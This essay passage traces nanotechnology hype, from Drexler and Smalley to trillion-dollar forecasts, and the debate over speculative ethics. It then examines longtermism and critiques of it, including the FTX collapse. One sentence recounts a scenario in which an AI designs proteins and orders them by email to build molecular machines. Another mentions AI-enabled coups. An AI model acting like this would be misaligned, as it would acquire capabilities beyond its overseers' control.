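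Cynthia Selin, who studies how people talk about the future, described this ambiguity in a 2007 article on expectations and nanotechnology. She argued that disputes over what counted as nanotechnology were often disputes about time. Drexler's vision of the distant future had given the field its appeal. Once governments were funding it, scientists and companies used the word for nearer-term work that they could deliver, and they had to distance themselves from his speculation.

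The chemist Richard Smalley did this most forcefully. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, and had campaigned for a national research programme. He worried that nanotechnology would lose public support because of frightening stories. In 2001 he argued in Scientific American that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit in the space available and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

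Drexler replied in an open letter, which the magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, where neither silicon crystals nor steel could be built, and asked what chemistry Drexler had that would work without it. Drexler described a miniature factory with computers and conveyors, in which holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short". He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

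Smalley had begun by attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. He was also wrong about enzymes, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some of them work in solvents other than water. But he asked a good question about which reactions would work, and Drexler answered it with theory rather than an experiment. According to The New Atlantis, nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but this is weak evidence for his machine because nobody had tried to build it.

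Smalley's side won the argument over the word "nanotechnology". Drexler was already calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion, and KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes American policy at the time as excluding molecular assembly. In 2004 Drexler wrote that molecular factories would not need self-replicating machines, and that his early warnings about runaway replicators had distorted the debate.

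### A trillion dollars by 2015

In 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation published a forecast that the world market for nanotechnology would exceed $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. The total included about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics and $180 billion for medicines. People usually quoted the forecast as a trillion dollars by 2015.

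Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a nanotechnology product. The consulting firm Lux Research estimated sales of "nano-enabled" products at $731 billion in 2012, and by its method the total passed $1 trillion around the end of 2013. BCC Research, another firm, put the 2012 market at about $21 billion. Lux's figure is about 35 times larger, mainly because it counted the full price of any finished product that contained nanotechnology. A $30,000 car with $150 worth of nanoparticles in its paint would add $30,000 to Lux's total but only $150 to BCC's.

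Chips raise the same difficulty. Manufacturers were already making transistors with parts smaller than 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, and world semiconductor sales came to about $335 billion in 2015. Counting all those sales as nanotechnology fulfils the electronics part of the forecast, but manufacturers would have shrunk their transistors anyway, since they had been following Moore's law for decades. The trillion-dollar forecast holds up on the broad count but fails badly on the narrow one, so forecasters can learn very little from it about whether nanotechnology did what its promoters said it would.

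Clinton's speech contained promises that are easier to check. He imagined storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, detecting tumours only a few cells across, and making materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight. He added that some of these goals might take twenty years or more. The first has come true, at least for the text of the library's books, usually estimated at 10 to 20 terabytes. Ten of today's largest memory cards hold that much in a stack about the size of a sugar cube. Doctors still cannot routinely find tumours of a few cells. Single carbon nanotubes are far stronger than steel, but nobody has worked out how to make large objects that keep that strength.

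Harper writes in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that the investment bubble failed and the label faded, while the useful parts became ordinary tools, materials and processes. The best-known example is the tiny capsule of fat that carries messenger RNA into cells in the Moderna and BioNTech Covid vaccines.

Drexler's own version of nanotechnology is much further behind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones asks why it didn't. Drexler's supporters often blame a conservative scientific establishment for blocking the work, but Jones rejects this explanation because disputes in America did not constrain laboratories in China or elsewhere. He thinks Drexler underestimated the practical difficulties and may have learned the wrong lesson from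 biology. The machinery in cells makes use of the constant jostling of molecules in a warm, wet environment, whereas Drexler wanted rigid parts like those in a factory.

Experiments in 2026 have reopened part of the argument with Smalley. Clarcia, Enright and colleagues (2026), at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, placed small units of carbon at chosen sites on a surface. They used mechanosynthesis, the method Drexler had proposed, in which a machine brings the reacting molecules together. Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication* (2026), added and removed single silicon atoms and pairs of carbon atoms. Drexler was right that mechanical positioning can control a chemical reaction without fingers or water. Smalley's prediction of a very short list still stands. The carbon work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and Future Timeline (2026)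 calls practical applications a distant goal. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, no machine can yet build another machine this way.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi read the book around 1990 and believed it, but by 2004 he no longer did. In a July 2026 update to his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995), he still strongly recommends the book as a model of serious speculation and says that real nanotechnology would have come later, or never, without Drexler's vision. Van Lente's account of how promises become commitments makes this claim about Drexler's influence plausible, though it can't be tested.

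### From "if" to "then"

By the mid-2000s there was money for studying nanotechnology's effects on society. Audétat (2022) recalls in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that European officials who felt they had to fund the technology to stay competitive also brought in STS researchers to advise them. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, points out that nanoethics began before most of its subject matter existed, unlike bioethics, which began when modern medicine and biotechnology were already established.

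Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called much of this work speculative ethics, by which he meant treating a merely possible technology as if its problems were already here. In the argument he described, a writer usually begins with a conditional that nobody can object to, such as "If people could ever stop ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to killing." The discussion then moves on to the urgent moral question in the second half of the sentence. Soon the writer drops the "if" without any new evidence about ageing, and treats a person who merely doubts that the research will succeed as an accomplice to murder.

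Nordmann did not attribute the last step to any author, and a reader in 2007 might have suspected him of inventing an opponent. Andreessen has since come close to taking that step by claiming that slowing AI causes deaths and is a form of murder.

Nordmann thought several habits helped the "if" to disappear. One is to extrapolate from recent progress. According to the minutes of a 2006 workshop, paralysed patients with brain implants could transmit 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Another is to make the new technology look like a small step beyond old ones, as when the bioethicist Arthur Caplan called farming and plumbing attempts "to transcend our nature". Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier for human beings to live in but doesn't change their limits. A third is to shift the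 burden of proof, so that doubters must show that a technology will not arrive.

He had three objections to the result. First, it presents guesses as foresight. Second, it uses up ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on remote possibilities while present technologies go unexamined. His examples included deep brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods, and radio tags that track people and objects. Third, he thought it impossible to judge an "enhanced" humanity, because people have no standpoint outside their own lives from which to say what would count as better. This last objection works only against plans to remake human beings, since anyone can understand why grey goo would be bad.

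Nordmann contrasted this with climate change, where people first established that the warming was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He wanted ethicists to begin similarly, by asking how credible a promise is and what it requires of people now. He applied this to opponents of enhancement as well as its supporters, because a critic who condemns an imaginary technology also helps make it seem real. The historian Lee Vinsel later criticized a similar practice, which he called criti-hype. Jones restated Nordmann's argument in *Against nanoethics* (Soft Machines), using molecular manufacturing as the example.

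The brain implants turned out better than Nordmann expected, and the workshop was right about the direction of the research, though it predicted results too early. In 2023 two American teams reported that patients who could no longer speak intelligibly had used implants to produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann had doubted that this research would lead to speech, because thoughts have meaning and scientists had never located meanings in the brain. The new implants avoid this problem by decoding the mouth and tongue movements that a patient tries to make.

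Nordmann also criticised Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann took this to mean that everyone must take seriously whatever nobody can prove impossible. Bostrom's advice looks sound after the AI progress of the past few years, but someone could have written the same sentence about molecular assemblers in 2006, and those have barely advanced. An argument from ignorance supports both warnings equally, so distinguishing them requires something else, such as evidence about what laboratories can already do. Bostrom was aware of how little anyone knew, and his *Technological revolutions* (2007) lists the unpredictability of long-term effects among the difficulties of judging a technology early.

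### Roache's reply and the value of waiting

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that avoiding speculation would leave science without ethical guidance while researchers were still choosing what to develop, and would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should focus their effort where it protects or produces the most value, which means considering how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A severe enough harm can be worth preparing for even if it is very improbable.

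Two hypothetical risks show where this reply succeeds and where it needs more support: a new industrial particle that may damage people's lungs, and a self-replicating device that may escape control. We assume that preparing in time prevents all the harm, and that warning signs appear only if the danger is real.

| | Particle | Replicating device |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without preparation | 10% | 1% |
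| Size of the harm | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of preparing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Time needed to prepare | 2 years | 15 years |
| Warning before the harm | 10 years | 5 years |

The particle and the device have the same expected loss (probability multiplied by stakes), so which to work on first depends on how long preparation takes. With the particle, a government can wait for the signs and still have eight years to spare. It will have to pay only if they appear, so waiting costs $10 million on average ($0.1 \times 100$ million), compared with $100 million for acting today. With the device, the signs would come ten years too late, so waiting would save $100 million but leave an expected loss of $1 billion.

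Nordmann's preference for problems close at hand would put the particle first, which is the wrong choice with these numbers. (Real particles can give much less useful warning. Asbestos, for example, causes cancer decades after people breathe it in.) But the case for acting on the device depends on the 1 per cent chance of harm. The two costs are equal when that chance is 0.1 per cent. At 0.05 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million and a government should leave the device alone. In 2007 nobody could have said with any confidence whether the higher or lower figure was right for replicators, and vivid stories tend to push such guesses upwards.

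It therefore made sense to start with an inexpensive step, finding out more about the "if". The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to about this, since Nordmann wanted ethicists to test whether promises were credible and Roache's calculation needs probabilities. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in his letters to Smalley. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reported that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do, and recommended funding researchers who could back up their theories with experiments.

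Later philosophers have mostly tried to say what speculation is good for. Grunwald accepts it as a way of thinking about future technology, provided that writers make clear how much they know, but denies that it is applied ethics. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts strange examples in basic moral theory but thinks they can do real harm in applied ethics if they draw attention from urgent matters. By contrast, Diane Michelfelder argues in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* that speculation lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked. Nordmann and Hansson's worry depends on how scarce attention is, which is a factual question, and Nordmann never showed that philosophers who stopped writing about immortality would have written about radio tags instead.

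### From nanotechnology to AI risk

Drexler was already worried about AI when he wrote his book. He was affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the time, and Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", which Baum quotes, Drexler describes thinking machines and self-copying assemblers as dangers to humanity and all other life. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering in a Wired essay that called for limits on some kinds of research. Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, recalls Joy's alarm while urging readers not to fall for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" again.

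Early writers on AI risk borrowed some of this material directly. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly end, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machines. Drexler later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, where he published a report on AI in 2019. Jones notes that many people in Silicon Valley now expect AI to deliver molecular nanotechnology, but he doubts that AI will help if the obstacle is the physics itself.

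This history gives some reason to check warnings about AI that rely on assemblers, because predictions about assemblers have a poor record so far. It is no evidence against warnings that rely on other things, such as AI systems that can break into computers. Critics can also test more about AI than they could about assemblers, since anyone can try out an AI system today, while Smalley and Drexler were arguing in 2003 about a machine that did not exist.

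Audétat tries to explain why frightening stories about both technologies spread so widely. He describes a "regime of promising", in which researchers compete for grants, governments compete for technological leadership, and all of them compete for a fixed supply of public attention. From the late 1990s promoters promised cures and abundance, until, he suggests, these futures sounded too good to be credible. Talk of disruption then attracted more attention and sounded more realistic. His main example is a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The study became famous around the world, while a 2014 Pew survey in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses received almost no attention.

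The order of events does not quite fit, because Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of nanomachines that kill people, appeared while the optimistic promises were at their height. The Pew survey also lacked a striking number, which may explain its obscurity better than its hopeful message does. But Audétat's example does illustrate Nordmann's point about the vanishing "if". Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, but the Huffington Post announced in its headline that 47 per cent of all jobs "will be automated by 2034".

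## Longtermism and its critics in social theory

Roache answered Nordmann by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Longtermists do the same, but they count everyone who would otherwise have been born later among the victims of a catastrophe that ends humanity. The harm is then so large that even a very small chance of preventing it can outweigh the other good a donor could do.

Philosophers at Oxford began calling this view longtermism around 2017, and historians, media scholars and political philosophers have since criticized it. Some reject a premise of the argument, some say the conclusion doesn't follow, and some object to how longtermists use their money and influence, which could be a problem even if the argument were sound.

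### The argument, premise by premise

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the far future, which begins about a century from now, matters most. They limit the claim to the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money meant to do good and which career to choose. In those decisions, they argue, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

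Their moral premise is that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, claims that all the consequences of an action matter, and that their importance does not depend on when they happen. A child's death from malaria would be as bad in the year 2500 as it is today. Greaves and MacAskill also initially assume that additional happy lives make the world better, so extinction is bad partly because it prevents people from being born. Many philosophers reject this assumption because someone who is never born cannot miss anything. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper explains that longtermists can do without it, because people can also affect how well future lives go.

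The next premise is that the expected number of future people is very large. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least $10^{24}$. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so unlikely but enormous possibilities dominate it. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance that $10^{36}$ people will live across the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ to the expected number. For readers who distrust such scenarios, Greaves and MacAskill also use a low estimate of $10^{18}$ and a "restricted" one of $10^{14}$, which corresponds to ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years.

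Longtermism also requires that people can predictably affect the far future. The effects of most actions become impossible to foresee after a while, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this "washing out" is a natural reason to doubt their view. They answer that some conditions persist once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and a dictatorship run by superintelligent AI might be another. Changing the odds of entering such a condition therefore has effects that do not wash out.

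The last premise is that actions of this kind do more good per dollar than the best alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill compare them with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their estimates for three ways of reducing catastrophic risk are as follows.

| Lives saved per $100 | $10^{24}$ future people | $10^{18}$ | $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
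| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three options beat bednets with either of the larger populations, but only AI does with the smallest. The AI figures rest on Greaves and MacAskill's judgements that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. The estimate could be 4,000 times too high and AI spending would still match bednets. But a reader who doubts that people will settle space or build conscious machines has to rely on the AI row. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the arguments for AI catastrophe may also weaken the case for longtermism, and make spending on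 poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive.

The argument so far is about which option is best. To show that people ought to choose it, Greaves and MacAskill add that someone should take a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They think that choosing between charities usually meets these conditions. Andreas Mogensen finds strong grounds for rejecting this step in *Staking our future*. A critic who agrees with him can accept every number in the table and still deny that anyone has a duty to act on it.

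### Checking Bostrom's multiplication

Critics most often quote older calculations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) first supposes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes $10^{16}$ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, then saves $10^8$ lives on average, which matches his figure of a hundred times a million.

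His second sum uses $10^{52}$ lives, most of them digital minds running on computers across the universe. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considers a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-20}$:

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30} \text{ lives}$$

Bostrom says the result is worth a hundred billion ($10^{11}$) times as much as a billion lives, but the correct multiple is $10^{21}$, so he understated his own conclusion by a factor of ten billion. Critics have repeated the sentence to show how extreme the view is without noticing that the correct figure is even larger. If a correction of that size changes nobody's mind, the exact number probably never persuaded anyone.

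A more serious problem is that both calculations assume that humanity, once it escapes one danger, will enjoy the whole of its future. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the matter typically put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent this century. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century and humanity survives this one, it can expect to survive only four more on average ($0.8 / 0.2$). With ten billion lives a century, the expected future contains 40 billion people instead of $10^{14}$. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.04 lives, hardly more than the same amount spent on bednets.

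Longtermists reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk can fall. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, compares our time to a narrow path along a precipice with a place of safety beyond it. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that humanity reaches safety and lasts for the million years of the restricted estimate, $100 of AI safety work saves about one life, forty times as many as $100 spent on bednets. But this result depends on a judgement about how likely technology and politics are to stay safe for a million years, and past forecasts offer little guidance on that.

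Even with generous numbers, Greaves and MacAskill worry about "fanaticism", or giving up a sure benefit for a minute chance of a huge one. Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. They reply that rules for avoiding such gambles also have strange consequences. They add that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety might have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which isn't absurdly small. For one person giving $10,000, they put the chance at perhaps one in ten billion. They list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost estimates and our ignorance of long-run effects.

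### Institutions and the sources of wealth

In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book on effective altruism for the *London Review of Books*. She complained that he passed over the deep causes of poverty, including debt, war and the exploitation of labour, and left the world's institutions as they were. She anticipated the effective altruist's reply that people should work for political change if it does the most good, and argued that comparing a revolution with bednets would require putting a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world.

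That was a fair point against a movement that mostly recommended health charities with good trial evidence. Longtermists, however, routinely estimate the odds of unrecognisably different worlds. If they can direct a billion dollars on a rough guess about AI dictatorships, they can't leave out trade unions or wealth taxes on the grounds that the effects are too hard to estimate.

Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traces the problems with longtermism to its method. Longtermists judge outcomes from a detached standpoint by adding up well-being. Crary argues that nobody can recognise a systematic injustice this way, because doing so requires knowing the history and workings of the institutions that keep producing it. She also finds Peter Singer's milder proposal, to drop the focus on extinction and return to fighting poverty, inadequate because Singer uses the same method.

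Crary's main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, but Crary thinks they barely consider that protecting the climate may require large economic changes, which their billionaire supporters would dislike. They also rank AI and engineered diseases above climate change because these seem more likely to cause extinction. Crary finds this callous when climate change is already killing and displacing people, with most of the harm falling on groups that have a long history of mistreatment. She adds that wealthy foundations use tax exemptions to shape public life while answering to almost nobody.

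The ranking does follow from longtermist premises, so this is a disagreement about values that better data on deaths from heat would not resolve. Crary's claim about method is harder to defend. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill discusses the campaign to abolish slavery at length, as a case of organised people changing a society's values for good. He also writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary calls this empty rhetoric because MacAskill then recommends giving to charities. She may be right about his priorities, but the book shows that a longtermist can recognise that institutions matter.

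Some longtermists now study institutions. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) argues that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. This fits the worry about fanaticism, which is weaker for governments because they can change the odds of a catastrophe far more than one donor can. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects thirty chapters by supporters and critics, and one of its four main questions is how to design and reform political and legal institutions. In a 2025 report on "AI-enabled coups", Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. They wanted checks on the people who run AI companies as well as on governments.

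Critics of the technology industry could endorse that warning about concentrated power, but it concerns power that someone might seize later. Crary asked about the power that rich donors have now, how they got it, and whether a movement that needs their money can examine it freely. Longtermists could study this with their own methods, but their need for that money gives them an obvious reason to find other topics more pressing.

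### What happens to the past and the present

Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, treats longtermism as a newer companion to the Californian Ideology. He focuses on how much weight people give to the past, present and future. Believers in progress took the past as their evidence and saw the present as one stage on the way to something better. The historian François Hartog thinks this outlook has given way to "presentism", in which people can hardly see beyond the present. According to Kessler, longtermists fit neither description. They see the present as uniquely dangerous and important, but only because of its effect on an enormous future, and they give the past almost no weight.

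Kessler draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote his theses on history in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. Benjamin thought that stories of progress leave behind, as debris, the people and ways of life that do not fit. He proposed recovering discarded fragments of the past and setting them against the present. Kessler suggests starting with the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where the labour of enslaved people helped enrich All Souls College, Oxford.

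As an account of what longtermists actually write, this is overdrawn. MacAskill's chapter on abolition is about the past, and Greaves and MacAskill use the lifespans of earlier species to estimate ours. Kessler also says that Bostrom dismisses the slave trade and the Holocaust as "mere ripples" in the history of life. Bostrom used the phrase in 2002 about disasters such as the world wars and epidemics, and did not mention either of those two. (He did include the Holocaust in 2013 in a list of horrors too small to show on a graph of world population.)

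But Kessler's example contains a good objection that he does not spell out. A sum of future benefits leaves out debts. If a college holds money that came from slavery, the descendants of the enslaved may have a claim on it, regardless of which use would do the most good in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill's duty to choose the best option applies only when no serious constraint rules it out, and owing the money to someone else looks like such a constraint. This limits which money longtermists are free to direct, but it would equally stop the college from spending the money on bednets, so it does not affect their comparison of the two causes.

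Another problem is how much weight longtermism gives the present. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people could often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, at least to begin with. *Eigenism* (2026) still quotes this line as a sign that strict impartiality threatens to alienate people from their own time. *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, an announcement of the 2021 version, mentions a revised definition, but the revision still lets people identify the best options by looking first at the far future alone. Greaves and MacAskill stress that the claim is comparative and that saving a life with a bednet remains a large benefit, but this does little for someone who doesn't get the bednet.

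In practice the two aims often overlap. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people already alive. In a simplified version of the calculation, cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in a thousand would save about 330,000 American lives on average. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so the cut would be worth over $3 trillion to the United States even without counting future generations. Much of what longtermists want can therefore be justified without longtermism. But the argument doesn't help with Crary's case, where adapting poor countries to a hotter climate competes with other spending.

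Kemper (2024), in *Deep Time and Microtime*, extends the discussion of time to mines and data centres. He begins with the Clock of the Long Now, a machine meant to run for thousands of years and encourage people to think in generations. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly helped found the organisation behind it, and Jeff Bezos, who made his fortune from one-click shopping and same-day delivery, gave $42 million. Kemper sees the same contrast between long and short timescales throughout the industry, which uses up minerals that took billions of years to form in order to save fractions of a second. He cites a company that drilled through the Allegheny Mountains to lay a cable between Chicago and New York that made financial trading 1.3 milliseconds faster.

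Kemper argues that Silicon Valley funds longtermism because talk of a vast future makes the industry's resource extraction seem justified. His evidence about minerals and cables is solid, but he infers the motive from the fact that the philosophy suits the donors, and he doesn't show that any company extracted more because of it. Longtermists also have reasons to extract less. MacAskill argues for leaving easily reached coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it to rebuild industry. Kemper has better support for his claim that longtermist authors worry about future AI while paying little attention to the environmental costs of today's computing industry.

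### Who defines a good future

Extinction is easy to recognise, but the definition of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which someone has to define. Bostrom ties that potential to "technological maturity", a level of production and control over nature close to the highest possible. He would class a billion years of contented human life at roughly today's level of technology as permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success.

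*Whose future?* (Böhnert, 2025) examines how governments plan for long-lasting problems such as nuclear waste. It does not mention longtermism, but it offers a way to think about it. Böhnert notices that such planning often refers to a "we" that knows, studies and copes with things, as if everyone shared one position. He explains how some views drop out by drawing on Ludwik Fleck, who studied scientific communities in the 1920s and 1930s and thought that training in a field teaches people to notice certain problems and find other concerns irrelevant, usually without realising it. Böhnert cites scholars who point out that many Native Americans have already lived through an apocalypse, so a plan that places all catastrophe in the future leaves out their experience. He wants planners to include people from outside the dominant way of thinking because they are better placed to see its assumptions.

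Applied to longtermism, this challenges the premise that futures can be compared on a single scale. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related complaint about existential-risk research. This challenge does not show that Bostrom's scale is wrong, and longtermists can reply that they are uncertain about values and want to keep humanity's options open, since extinction would close every option, including those Böhnert's outsiders prefer.

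The reply works less well for recent longtermist writing, which has shifted its focus from survival towards the quality of the future. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill considers a case in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but, if it survives, will achieve only a tenth of the value it could. The expected value of the future is then $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, while making a surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain 36 times as large. This is a serious answer to the charge that longtermists care only about how many people live, but it also makes it far more important who decides which future counts as the best and which is worth only a tenth as much.

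Some critics question how much longtermists can know about the future. global dis:connect compares them to Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who predicts the course of history for centuries ahead. Greaves and MacAskill can say that extinction would be permanent without knowing who would have lived or what those people would have done. The comparison is fairer when they turn to AI, because they must judge which efforts today would make a future AI's values better rather than worse.

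Elites have claimed to speak for all of humanity's future before. *Jet set science* (2025), an article in *Time & Society*, places the history of long-term futures among these elites and the institutions that supplied their knowledge. During the Cold War, for example, forecasters from East and West worked together at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, as Andersson and Rindzevičiūtė describe in *The political life of prediction* (2012). From the late 1960s, forecasting promoted the idea that all countries faced common long-term problems. Both sides presented it as neutral, but it also helped to build new structures of global governance.

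The history explains why a small group of experts might come to think that it can define everyone's problems, but it doesn't show that the problems were imaginary. Acid rain, for example, was making lakes acidic. Unelected researchers at the same institute built a computer model of it, which European governments used to negotiate a 1994 agreement on cutting sulphur emissions.

### Harm for the sake of the future

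Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of longtermism who had worked on existential risk, published the best-known attack on it in the magazine *Aeon* in October 2021. Torres argued that if the future may contain astronomical value, almost any harm today looks small beside a slightly better chance of securing it. A powerful person who believed this could justify war, oppression or letting millions die, as earlier believers in a perfect society had justified violence. Torres could cite Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that states might sometimes have to violate another country's sovereignty to prevent an existential disaster. In 2019 Bostrom considered near-total surveillance as protection against cheap weapons that could destroy civilisation.

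Torres objects to the inference that if an outcome would be best, people may do whatever brings it about. Greaves and MacAskill also reject that inference, in a note about the French Revolution. They write that longtermism does not justify the guillotine, even if the revolution had good long-run effects. Moral rules against such acts may be absolute or nearly so, they argue, and in almost every case another course of action would do a similar amount of good without breaking them. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. Bostrom, too, describes preventing existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb and says there are clearly other moral ends.

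This is a good reply for the argument as Greaves and MacAskill state it, since their duty to choose the best option applies only when no serious constraint is in the way. But a strict utilitarian doesn't believe in such constraints, and could accept longtermism, ignore the note about the guillotine and reach Torres's conclusion. Many utilitarians would add that fixed rules against killing and fraud have better results than case-by-case judgement, because people who break them for a higher cause are so often wrong about the consequences. That gives utilitarians a reason to reject atrocity in ordinary circumstances, but doesn't rule it out in principle.

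Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty, the idea that people who are unsure which ethical theory is right should give weight to several. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance that killing is absolutely wrong then has a reason not to kill. But if she combines the theories by multiplying each one's probability by the value at stake under it, the theory that counts $10^{52}$ future lives can outweigh all the others, even when she thinks it is probably false. She still needs a way to limit the influence of very large numbers, which is the fanaticism problem again.

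### The collapse of FTX

The FTX fraud is the nearest thing so far to a test of Torres's warning. In 2012 MacAskill advised Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, to take a well-paid job and give away much of his income. Bankman-Fried later founded FTX, which became one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2022 he and his colleagues set up the Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, with MacAskill as an adviser. According to Crary, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised.

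FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some evidence connects Bankman-Fried's crime to his ideas. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing worked within that theory. In an interview months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. He said yes, with some caveats. Each bet raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so ten bets raise it by about 22 per cent, but the chance that the world survives all ten is $0.51^{10}$, or roughly one in 840.

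Bankman-Fried therefore publicly accepted the kind of gamble that Greaves and MacAskill call fanatical, and by Ellison's account he rejected the constraints that their argument relies on. This supports Torres's claim that some people will adopt the dangerous version of the idea. But it is only one case, and many financiers have stolen from their customers without any philosophical motive. The case also doesn't bear on how many people will live in the future or whether asteroid surveys are worth the money.

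The FTX case is more informative about longtermism as a movement. Effective altruists had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018, but leading organisations still accepted his money and the reputation that came with it. They had few other donors of that size, so they had a great deal to lose by asking where the money came from. Crary considers the fraud itself a side issue because she thinks the movement would be just as corrupt if its donors obeyed the law. But the fraud gave longtermists a practical reason to ask the question that she and Srinivasan had already raised on principle.

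## The TESCREAL thesis that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics

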